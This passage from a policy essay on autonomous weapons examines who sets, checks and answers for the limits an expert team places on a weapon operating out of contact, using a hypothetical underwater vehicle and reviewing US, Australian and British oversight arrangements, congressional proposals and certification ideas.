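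The number of different situations that fit a target description matters more than the weapon's freedom to interpret it. The vehicle in the strait has almost no such freedom, because it only matches a sound, but it would still sink the evacuees. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the philosopher Susanne Burri's proposal that commanders should use autonomous weapons only where they can identify sufficient conditions for killing to be morally permissible. By that standard, approving a type of target covers each instance only if fitting the description is enough to make the attack permissible. "A landing ship of this class" would meet that standard if the team could rule out civilians aboard, but the team can't do so in this case.

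Britain faced a similar problem with its Brimstone missile, which could search for targets inside an area, or "kill box", that its operator chose. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that a version with only this autonomous mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept a salvo fired at one particular line of tanks, because a person has chosen those tanks, but they think that with a kill box the missile chooses the target.

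They also argue that decisions to kill should come from a moral agent, out of respect for the people who die. This objection would remain even if the description never let in a wrong target. Burri replies that a machine following its program is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this reduces a decision about someone's life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. Their objection also has implications for older weapons, since a gunner who shells a map coordinate may know nothing about the people there. But the gunner still decides to attack that place at that time, and nobody makes such a decision about the ship attacked on day 15.

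### How long does approval last?

Even a well-chosen description can become inadequate as events change. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), from a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, treats warships as a relatively easy case because a warship is unlikely to become anything else during a mission. But knowing that a ship is a warship doesn't establish who is aboard.

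Amoroso and Tamburrini require a commander to be highly confident that the real situation resembles the planned one in every relevant respect. Devitt proposes that the machine note where the situation differs from the data in its directive, but it can note only what its sensors measure, and the vehicle can't hear passengers.

The team could turn this concern into a time limit. Suppose intelligence officers put the chance that an evacuation begins at 1 percent on any given day. The probability that none has begun after *n* days is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 95 percent after five days and 81 percent after 21. A commander who would accept at most a 5 percent chance that an evacuation had begun could approve a five-day patrol. If the plan depended on three independent assumptions, each with the same daily risk of failing, the limit would fall to one day. The 1 percent would be a guess,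 but other people could question it more easily than a general assurance that conditions are stable.

None of this helps if the commander learns of the evacuation while the vehicle is still out. Devitt relies here on the lawyers Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie, who argue that a device can be under command while separated from people in space and time, provided it has an adequate connection to an identifiable person who directs its activities and is accountable for its behaviour. The officer who signed the directive is identifiable and accountable, but can no longer direct the vehicle. A crewed submarine may also be out of contact for weeks, but its crew can still decide not to fire.

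The answer also depends on when the attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins when someone activates the weapon, because anything in the area that fits the target description is in danger from then on. On that view, the whole three-week patrol is one attack, and the duty to call it off applies throughout. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that a strike's legality depends on whether the target was lawful when someone launched the strike, given what the commander knew. That test works well for a shell that lands within a minute, but on day 1 of the patrol nobody has chosen a ship to assess. If the strike begins instead when the torpedo leaves the vehicle, no person is there to assess the ship.

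The navy could restore some control by having the vehicle rise each night to receive a coded message renewing its permission to attack. Without the message, it would stop attacking. The enemy could then stop its attacks by jamming the signal, and might detect it near the surface. A nightly check would also fall short of the supervision the ICRC wants, since an evacuation could begin an hour after the check. But the commander could stop the mission within a day of hearing about the evacuation.

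Supervision also has weaknesses. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that as weapons become faster, a supervisor may have only the illusion of control, and that automation bias is worse when a person's only role is to override the machine. The wider loop is therefore a reasonable account of control over weapons that act soon after launch against targets that are hard to mistake for anything else. It doesn't fit the 21-day patrol, because the navy has time to discover that it made a mistake but can't do anything about it.

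### Who answers for the attack?

If the vehicle sinks the ship, the commander could be legally responsible in two ways. Direct responsibility is for the commander's own acts and omissions, such as ordering an unlawful attack. Indirect responsibility, often called command responsibility, is for crimes by subordinates. It applies if the commander knew or had reason to know about the crimes and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

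Indirect responsibility is hard to apply to a machine's actions because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, which a machine can't do. It could apply if a technician deliberately loaded unlawful limits and the commander ignored the warning signs. Otherwise, prosecutors would have to focus on the commander's own decision to launch.

They would also have to prove the mental element, which is what the commander intended or knew. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this can create an accountability gap. A commander could say that the situation changed unexpectedly or that the software made a bizarre mistake, and everyone else could say that their own role was limited. A court might then convict nobody of an act that would have been a war crime if a person had chosen the target.

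West, a Canadian law professor and former army officer, thinks critics exaggerate this gap. Civilian deaths do not always mean someone committed a crime, whatever the weapon, so she asks whether AI makes it harder to hold people accountable. She would ask whether the commander reasonably understood the weapon, authorised it in line with its intended use and the law, and met a commander's duties if something went wrong. A commander who failed any of these tests would be liable if a war crime followed. If the investigation instead found a manufacturer, programmer or operator at fault, they could be held accountable too.

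West's tests resemble a standard of reasonable care, however, and a careless commander may lack the intent or knowledge that a war crimes conviction requires. Amoroso and Tamburrini's later paper lists only intent and knowledge, while the earlier one also includes recklessness. This difference could decide the case of a commander who saw the estimate of a 19 percent chance of an evacuation by day 21 and launched anyway. The commander took a serious risk but did not know that civilians would be aboard, and might be guilty if recklessness is enough. Otherwise, a national military court might still punish the commander for neglect of duty, a lesser charge.

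The outcome would depend on what an inquiry found.

| What the inquiry finds | Who might answer for it |
|---|---|
| The commander knew that civilians would be aboard and launched anyway | The commander, for a war crime |
| A technician secretly added unlawful targets | The technician, and the commander too if there was reason to know |
| An intelligence officer hid a report of the planned evacuation | The officer |
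| The team had the report, but nobody read it | Perhaps nobody under international criminal law, though the state may have failed to take precautions |
| The ship was really a ferry, and the manufacturer had hidden tests in which the software confused the two | The people who hid the tests |
| Nobody could reasonably have known | Probably nobody, and the state may not have broken the law |

West divides faultless failures into malfunctions, which are unforeseeable hardware failures, and errors, which are unforeseeable software failures. She sees no crime in either. But a particular mistake can be unforeseeable even when everyone knows that the software will make some. Suppose each patrol has a 2 percent chance of a wrongful attack and the navy sends out 100. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87 percent. The officials who approved all 100 patrols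 should expect a wrongful attack, even though no single commander does.

A directive's written record would help investigators, but it could also encourage a team to examine fewer scenarios, since a commander who never hears of a danger is harder to convict. Courts would need to ask what a competent team would have examined, as well as what the team wrote down.

### The adviser, the manufacturer and the state

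A commander who takes legal advice remains responsible for the attack. But the duty to take precautions falls on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and an adviser who helps write the target description may be planning it. Boulanin and colleagues include groups of planners among the users who must apply the law. The duty could extend to the whole expert team, but courts have not yet settled this for autonomous weapons. An adviser who knowingly helps to disguise an unlawful attack could be an accomplice. An honest mistake about the law would more likely lead to professional discipline.

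Manufacturers are further from the decision. Devitt's distinction between what the manufacturer designed and what the commander authorised would help if the software confused a ferry with a landing ship, but many failures involve both. The manufacturer may have tested the sound recogniser only in deep water, and the commander may have used it in a shallow strait. The directive would have to show whether the manufacturer disclosed this limit in its testing and whether anyone on the team noticed it.

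A state is responsible for its wrongful acts under international law, even if no court can convict an individual. It may owe compensation, and some scholars would make it pay for all civilian damage from autonomous weapons, regardless of fault. Victims' families would then not have to prove what the commander knew. Amoroso and Tamburrini object to treating this as a substitute for criminal trials, because compensation repairs harm but doesn't condemn the act as punishment would. They cite the Nuremberg tribunal's view that people, not "abstract entities", commit international crimes. A rich state might also treat compensation as an ordinary cost of using the weapons.

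### One commander or the whole team?

When many people contribute to a harmful result, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In the case of the landing ship, an intelligence officer may have underestimated the chance of an evacuation, a simulation expert may have left evacuations out, and a lawyer may have assumed that someone else had checked. Together, these small mistakes would amount to a very large one. West rightly replies that every weapon passes through many hands, but an expert team adds more people and puts them closer to the decision.

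The opposite danger is that one person takes the blame for everybody. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver on a motorway. The driver has no time to understand the situation but still gets the blame for a badly designed system. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) raises the same concern about decision-support software, where the legal burden falls on a final operator who may lack the time or information to challenge a recommendation.

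Devitt recognises the danger and calls a soldier in this position a "cooked apple", as distinct from a "bad apple" who knowingly does wrong. She does not hold the cooked apple responsible. Advance planning keeps operators out of this role because none of them is present at the attack, but it may put the commander in it. Devitt would not hold a misled commander morally responsible, but the commander would still be the obvious person to blame, having signed the directive.

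She nevertheless wants identified people in the chain of command to be responsible. She considers whether a team that plans together should share responsibility, and compares this with the case of self-driving cars. Proposed Australian legislation would make the software company liable while the car drives itself. She rejects the comparison because acts of war are political and often use force against people. Other states need to know who ordered an attack to judge whether it was legitimate and proportionate. Naming a commander also prevents an armed force from attributing a decision to a process or a machine.

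Van Diggelen and colleagues hold that no single person in a military makes the moral decision, because command is spread over many people who each know different things. That is one argument for sharing responsibility, and another is that an expert who can't be blamed has less reason to delay a mission over a doubtful assumption. But if responsibility belongs only to the team as a whole, each member can leave the checking to the others, and the problem of many hands returns.

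Devitt is right that somebody identifiable must answer for the decision to launch, but the experts can be held responsible too, because one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. Each expert could sign for a specific part of the directive, such as the traffic estimate, the list of simulated situations or the legal assumptions, and the commander could sign for the decision to rely on them. If the vehicle then sank the evacuees' vessel, investigators could ask the intelligence officer about the 1 percent and the commander about the 21 days.

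## Who checks the team inside the armed forces?

Devitt doesn't name an independent reviewer for an advance control directive, but armed forces already employ lawyers, testers and senior officials who review weapons and attacks. Whether any of them could catch an expert team's mistakes depends on five conditions:

1. Separate information: the checker can look at evidence that the team didn't supply, such as a new photograph of the target.
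2. Competence: the checker knows enough about the law, the software or the enemy to recognise a mistake.
3. Time: the checker can finish before the machine sets out.
4. Power to stop: the mission can't go ahead over the checker's objection unless someone more senior overrules it and answers for doing so.
5. Protection from reprisal: an unwelcome objection doesn't cost the checker a job or a promotion.

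### How much does a second check help?

Suppose an expert team misses the fault in 10 percent of the flawed directives it drafts, and a checker misses 10 percent of the flawed directives that the team passes on. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past both is

10% × 10% = 1%.

Now suppose that half of the team's misses come from a faulty simulation, and the checker relies on the same simulation. The checker will miss all of those, which are 5 percent of the flawed directives, and a tenth of the other 5 percent:

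5% + 10% × 5% = 5.5%.

A better checker would hardly help, because one who missed only 1 percent of ordinary faults would still let 5.05 percent through. Giving the original checker a separate simulation with different faults would bring the figure back to 1 percent.

A lack of time or power can do as much damage. If the checker has separate information but can examine only half the directives, 5.5 percent of the flawed ones get through. The same percentage get through if the checker examines them all but commanders wrongly overrule half the objections, or if the checker keeps quiet about half the faults for fear of losing a promotion. In the last case, nobody else knows the check has failed, because there is no record of a disagreement.

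### Senior review

The strongest formal check in the US system is the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for certain autonomous weapons. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before the weapon enters service, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering.

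The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they engage only equipment and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed craft, also only against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

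The automatic gun that protects a base from drones would probably be exempt from senior review, as long as an operator could intervene. The underwater vehicle on a three-week patrol would need the review, but any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive it if there is an urgent military need.

A working group supports the reviewers. Its members come from the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff, and all must be government employees or serving personnel. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office that handles requests for review, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the group gathers the information senior leaders need and puts "the paper package together". The test office can contribute its own findings, so the reviewers don't have to rely entirely on the service that wants the weapon. But that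 service decides whether to submit the weapon for review, and the working group advises on this decision only if asked.

It is hard to tell how well senior review works. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The Pentagon later told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders can't tell whether the process has ever stopped one.

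Senior review also doesn't cover the expert team's work, because it approves weapons, not the parameters of each mission. The reviewers check that a weapon's design and intended use account for risks to anyone who isn't a target. Commanders must then use the weapon in keeping with that approval, and a modified version needs a new review if its software, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those approved. If the reviewers approved the underwater vehicle for attacks on landing ships, the expert team would still choose the strait, the engine sound and the 21-day patrol. If the reviewers had been shown five-day patrols, someone would have to ask whether 21 days was a substantial difference, and the team that wanted the longer patrol would be the first in a position to do so.

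### The test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that somebody other than a weapon's developers would judge how it performs in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, the office approves the test plans for major programmes and evaluates whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met the standards for testing. It also sets standards for the data that forces collect once a weapon is in service, and helps arrange monitoring to detect when changes in the weapon's surroundings call for new tests.

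That last duty could help an expert team directly. If testers had tried the underwater vehicle only in deep water, the office could warn the team that the results don't cover a shallow strait.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from about 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated other work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The office kept the duties that Congress had given it by law.

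The Pentagon wants to rely more on experience in the field. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Agincourt to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter from the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, who write that competitions, exercises and "combat performance" will determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts. They also promise that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper".

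Combat is a more realistic test than any simulation, and jamming or mud may expose faults that a test range would miss. But if a weapon flies 30 missions without a known wrongful attack, its failure rate could still be close to 10 percent, by the 3/*n* rule. Some wrongful attacks may also go undetected, because a unit can count the drones it launched but may never learn who was inside a vehicle that one of them destroyed. At a congressional hearing in September, covered by Military Times, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

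A combat trial shouldn't exempt a weapon from senior review. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon counts as fielded once it is in operational use, even if it is a prototype, and the directive's testing rules apply however the Pentagon buys it.

### The judge advocates

Judge advocates are the most likely of these reviewers to see the plan for a particular attack. Federal law forbids anyone in the Department of Defense to interfere with their independent advice to commanders. But it doesn't require commanders to follow that advice or guarantee that senior lawyers will keep their jobs.

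In February 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he didn't want military lawyers to be roadblocks. That September the Pentagon authorised up to 600 military lawyers to work as temporary immigration judges. Neither decision proves that any lawyer has since softened an opinion, and advice to commanders is rarely public. But lawyers may hesitate to object to a mission after the dismissals, and those working as immigration judges are unavailable to planning teams.

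The rules for defending against drones put a newer kind of pressure on reviewers. Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down or disable drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should complete a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's defences against drones.

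Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that it tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Lawyers' completed reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The earlier version sent them to a deputy general counsel, who was also meant to help coordinate a review before fielding.

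Some of this is justified. Drones have flown over American bases, soldiers may die while officials repeat a test that another service has already done, and a signed refusal can be better reasoned than silence. The ten days start only when the lawyer has the required information, which offers some protection if the lawyer can decide what is required. But ExecutiveGov mentions no signed explanation for approvals, so refusing may be more trouble than agreeing. If a force applied the same rules to expert teams, a lawyer who doubted the traffic estimate for a road would have to explain the delay, but would not have to explain accepting the estimate.

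### The civilian-harm centre

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan for reducing civilian harm, which included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for analysis and training. Federal law still requires the Pentagon to operate the centre. Specialists in civilian harm can give a team information that its targeting staff may not look for, such as when a market opens or which road families use to leave a town.

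In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general published a review of how the department was carrying out its policy on civilian harm. Military Times reports that the review found the programme had lost or reassigned personnel, funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. These problems affect more than one of the five conditions. With fewer specialists, each has less time for a given plan. Without a shared record of past harm, an expert team can't easily find out how often limits like its own have failed. A specialist whose warning was ignored also has one fewer way to reach senior leaders now that the committee has stopped meeting.

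Even when fully staffed, these specialists lacked the power to stop a strike. The officials who discussed the Minab strike acknowledged that the specialists' reviews were routine but not mandatory.

The inspector general is arguably more independent. President Trump dismissed the previous inspector general in January 2025, but the office still published findings that embarrassed the department. However, inspectors general usually examine programmes and past events, so they would be more likely to discover that a force had approved many directives carelessly than to stop one before launch.

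### The office for responsible AI

Directive 3000.09 requires senior reviewers to confirm that a weapon's AI is consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI. The office that should help developers meet these standards had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the strategy's 64 tasks were incomplete in April. A council that brings the department's AI staff together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had faced problems in those months that more collaboration could have eased.

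GAO also questioned officials from ten AI projects, which included tools for identifying targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The ten are a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, stressed that the guidelines come from a memo and aren't binding rules.

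If nobody tracks how a classifier performs in service, the error rate the expert team relies on comes from tests that may be years old, and a checker has no newer data to compare it with.

### Is Directive 3000.09 still in force?

Several of these checks depend on a directive that President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required an update by 3 September and annual reviews after that. On 16 September, Military Times still described the 2023 edition as current policy, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a successor since. It could have adopted one privately, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, so the public may not see all of the new rules.

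NSPM-11 doesn't mention senior review, and parts of it could support either a stricter or a looser directive. It calls for rigorous testing and oversight, but also for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can do that while a machine is out of contact, so a strict reading would rule out many of the missions Devitt has in mind. The Pentagon could answer that a machine is controllable if its operators can correct it whenever the link works. The new directive should say which reading applies.

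Senior review under the new directive might extend to software such as Maven if the Pentagon accepted CSIS's argument that targeting software is itself a weapon system.

Other changes in 2026 have mostly favoured speed. A Pentagon memo in January called for an "'AI-first' warfighting force", KJZZ reports. The April targeting doctrine that NDTV reported on is more cautious in places. It warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, contains new material on reducing civilian harm, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them.

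The Pentagon has meanwhile given more authority to people whose job is to get autonomous systems into use. Hegseth created a single manager for all uncrewed systems, as Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management*. The manager's small office advises on how to divide the money and is developing a faster way to buy weapons, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The services would still do most of the buying.

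Project Agincourt is also meant to create an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to start work by 1 October. Support in Congress looked uncertain in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

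A central command could help an expert team by collecting reports of failures from every theatre and warning a team in the Pacific about a fault that appeared in Europe. But if the organisation that promotes a weapon also judges the results, its reviewers may share its assumptions and deadlines. A Senate proposal would give a similar command authority over operational testing, which would make this problem worse unless the separate test office kept a say in testing.

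### Australia and Britain

Australia described its System of Control, Devitt's case study, in a 2019 paper for international talks on autonomous weapons. Unlike the Pentagon's senior review, the system includes controls on particular operations, which is where an advance control directive would fit. However, the chain of command that plans an operation is also responsible for most of these controls, and the system does not appear to include a separate reviewer for mission parameters.

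Australia has an inspector-general of the defence force who works outside the ordinary chain of command. In 2020 an inquiry for that office, led by the judge Paul Brereton, reported credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. With independence, legal skill and four years, the inquiry found what ordinary reporting had missed or concealed, but it came years too late to prevent the deaths.

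Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. They cover military AI in general, including decision-support software that the Pentagon's directive on weapons leaves out. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI, and project teams must assess the risks and refer the most serious ones upwards. These requirements give the check some authority, but the officer belongs to the organisation that wants the system. The rules also deal mainly with projects and systems, not with the limits for one mission.

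British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under this policy, a person can either supervise a weapon as it operates or set its operating limits beforehand, which comes close to Devitt's proposal. If Britain also required a person to select every target, an expert team could still prepare a weapon's limits, but the weapon could no longer search for its own targets while out of contact. The checker's task would be easier because there would be a particular target to examine.

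### How the arrangements compare

The ratings below are judgements based mostly on formal rules, so an individual could do better or worse than their rating, depending on how determined or careful they are. In the table, "higher commander" means the officer who takes ultimate responsibility under Devitt's proposal.

| Check | Separate information | Competence | Time | Power to stop | Protection from reprisal |
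|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US senior review | Some, through the test office and lawyers | High | Usually enough, unless officials waive the review | Yes, but only over the weapon | Weak, since the president can replace the reviewers |
| US test office | Yes, from its own evaluations | High | Less since the cuts | Partial, through test plans | Limited, since it works for the secretary who cut it |
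| Judge advocates | Only if they can ask for more evidence | High in law, mixed in software | Depends on the mission | No | The law protects their advice better than their posts |
| Civilian-harm specialists | Yes, about civilian life | High on civilian harm | Little since the cuts | No | Weak |
| Higher commander | Little, if the team writes the summary | Varies | Often little | Yes | Better, since the commander outranks the team |
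| Australia's System of Control | Yes for the weapon, less for the mission | Spread across many specialists | Depends on the stage | Yes, at several stages | Weaker inside the chain of command |
| Britain's JSP 936 | Some, from risk assessments | Depends on the senior officer's staff | Usually enough for projects | Yes, through senior approval | Unclear |

The reviewers who can stop a mission tend to depend on information from the team they are checking. Specialists who could bring new information can advise but cannot stop the mission.

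### The case for relying on commanders

Officials argue that a further check is unnecessary because commanders already answer for what their forces do. The April doctrine, as quoted by NDTV, makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area and for obeying the law of war. NSPM-11 attributes public trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability". The Pentagon told DefenseScoop in 2023 that Directive 3000.09 was designed to ensure that it could develop and field autonomous weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully.

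Part of this argument is strong. If an independent reviewer could veto a mission, a commander might approve a doubtful one and leave the reviewer to catch any mistake. Afterwards each could blame the other. Reviews also take time. When Hegseth announced the new command, he said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

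But holding commanders responsible doesn't give them information they lack. In the example with the shared simulation, 5 percent of the flawed directives get through because nobody looks at other evidence. A commander who fears a court martial will read the same simulation more carefully and still miss its fault. The threat of punishment also depends on somebody discovering the mistake, which may not happen when a machine attacks while out of contact.

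A check need not divide responsibility either. The reviewer could have the power to delay a launch until a higher commander changed the directive or overruled the objection in writing. Commanders would still make the decision, and investigators would know which commander had made it and what warning that commander had received.

The argument that checks take too long is weakest for the missions an expert team would plan. A two-day check adds little delay to a three-week patrol that the team has spent a month preparing. Even a gun that fires within seconds follows rules that may stay the same for months, so a reviewer can examine them before anyone switches the gun on. Urgent changes are harder to check, but a force could approve tighter limits at once and require a check before loosening them.

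An armed force could meet most of the five conditions itself. It could take a reviewer from another headquarters, provide an analyst and fresh imagery that the team hadn't used, and allow several days before launch. Protecting the reviewer from reprisal would be hardest, because the reviewer would still belong to the same force as the team, and officers who wanted the mission to go ahead might later sit on the reviewer's promotion board.

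## Who could check the team from outside?

An outsider can object to a directive without risking a military career. But outsiders usually know less about a mission than the people planning it, and most hear of an attack only after it has happened.

### Congress

Legislators can set rules for all future missions, for example by banning a type of weapon or refusing to pay for it. They do not help approve individual directives before launch.

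In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Today reports that an operator would have to be able to supervise and stop such a weapon, and that the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also write the existing senior review into law and set up a repository of failures and near misses. Commanders would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) connects that phrase with Senator Mark Kelly. The committee largely supports autonomous weapons, though, and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

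The rule on supervision would affect an expert team most. It could be read strictly enough to forbid the underwater vehicle's 21-day patrol or loosely enough to allow it, as could the requirement in President Trump's June memorandum that AI be controllable. The draft also makes the Pentagon's test office responsible for confirming that these weapons work against enemies who adapt, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

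These rules may never become law. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the Senate failed to open debate on the bill in July, and the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a common text in late November. If Congress doesn't pass one by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would then start again. Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, which based most of its rules on a bill he co-wrote.

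Congress can also ask questions. On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that holds hearings but can't pass laws, heard witnesses on military AI. Military Times reports that the hearing opened with a story from Iraq in 2004. Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He looked one of them in the eye, saw panic, and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were a groom's brothers, firing to celebrate his wedding. A team could easily approve "people firing a machine gun from a vehicle" as a target description, and perhaps nobody would question it until the weapon encountered people like these brothers.

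At the hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI contributed to each incident, which it doesn't have to do now. If Congress made that change, it could also ask whether each weapon was acting on limits set in advance, and whether it stayed within them. If most wrongful attacks fell within the limits, Congress would know to look at the teams that set them.

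*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists what legislators should ask Pentagon officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Officials could answer some questions about expert teams without revealing any mission, such as how many directives commanders have signed, how many of those someone outside the team has read, and how often an objection has changed a limit.

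The answers would still come from the people under scrutiny. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped to select the school at Minab, and the Pentagon hadn't released its findings by the September hearing. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the commission that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers. Companies may also become more cautious. A new executive order requires federal contractors to tell the White House about any questions they get from Congress about their government work, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter, the *Banner Brief*. Adam Smith, the Democrat in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, says oversight of the Pentagon will be his party's top priority there.

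### Certification before a contract

In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require AI systems to be certified before the Pentagon awards contracts for them. Developers would have to show that a system met standards for privacy, robustness, human oversight, verification and explainability. Each system would come with a "model card" listing its training data, the conditions in which testers had validated it, its known failures, and the kinds of mission it was not certified for.

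ARI uses Maven to show what such a card could reveal. Maven's image-recognition software had been trained on data from American operations in Afghanistan. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the software was of little use for tracking refugees there until developers added satellite images of Ukraine. A card listing only Afghan data would have warned users of this limitation. An expert team could refuse to approve software for conditions its card doesn't cover, so software certified only for dry roads could not be used to choose targets in snow.

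ARI wants certification this early because data and design choices largely determine how well people can oversee a system later. But ARI doesn't say who would certify the system. If the office that wanted to buy the system issued the certificate, the check would not really be independent.

Civil aviation has a stronger outside check. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a type of airliner before airlines can fly it, and can ground the type later. It expects failures that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone could never show this, because by the 3/*n* rule it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Engineers therefore analyse how each part can fail and add backups, so that a disaster requires several failures at once.

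That method works less well for AI. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) explains that formal verification methods are hard to apply to probabilistic systems. The evidence comes mainly from simulations and trials, which give only a partial picture, so even a careful certifier could give weaker assurances about targeting software than about an airliner.

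Certifiers can also rely too heavily on the manufacturer. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded it in 2019.

Nuclear regulators go further than aviation regulators in overseeing operations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each civilian power plant, stations inspectors there, and can order the plant to shut down. It therefore sees how people run a reactor as well as how engineers designed it. ARI's certificate would cover the software in the underwater vehicle but not the choice of strait or the length of the patrol. ARI doesn't propose a military equivalent of the resident inspector, who would sit near the expert team and read its directives.

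ARI's other proposal would affect particular missions by requiring that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. ARI argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and gain little from having more than about seven. Urgent defensive systems would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress. Nobody can make that decision while a weapon is out of contact, so a commander would presumably need a waiver for the 21-day patrol. Some legislators would then learn of the mission, though perhaps only after it had begun.

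### Courts and investigators

Judges rarely stop an attack. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to hear a case brought by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998. It held that the decision to attack was a political question for the president and Congress. Criminal courts and public inquiries can examine whether someone broke the law, but only afterwards and only if they can find out what happened.

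In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, written for the Canadian research institute CIGI, Marijan proposes preserving that information by having operators, commanders and legal advisers document their decisions throughout a system's life, in a form that people outside the organisation can review. Devitt's directive would already contain much of this, but Marijan's proposal would also give outsiders a right to read it.

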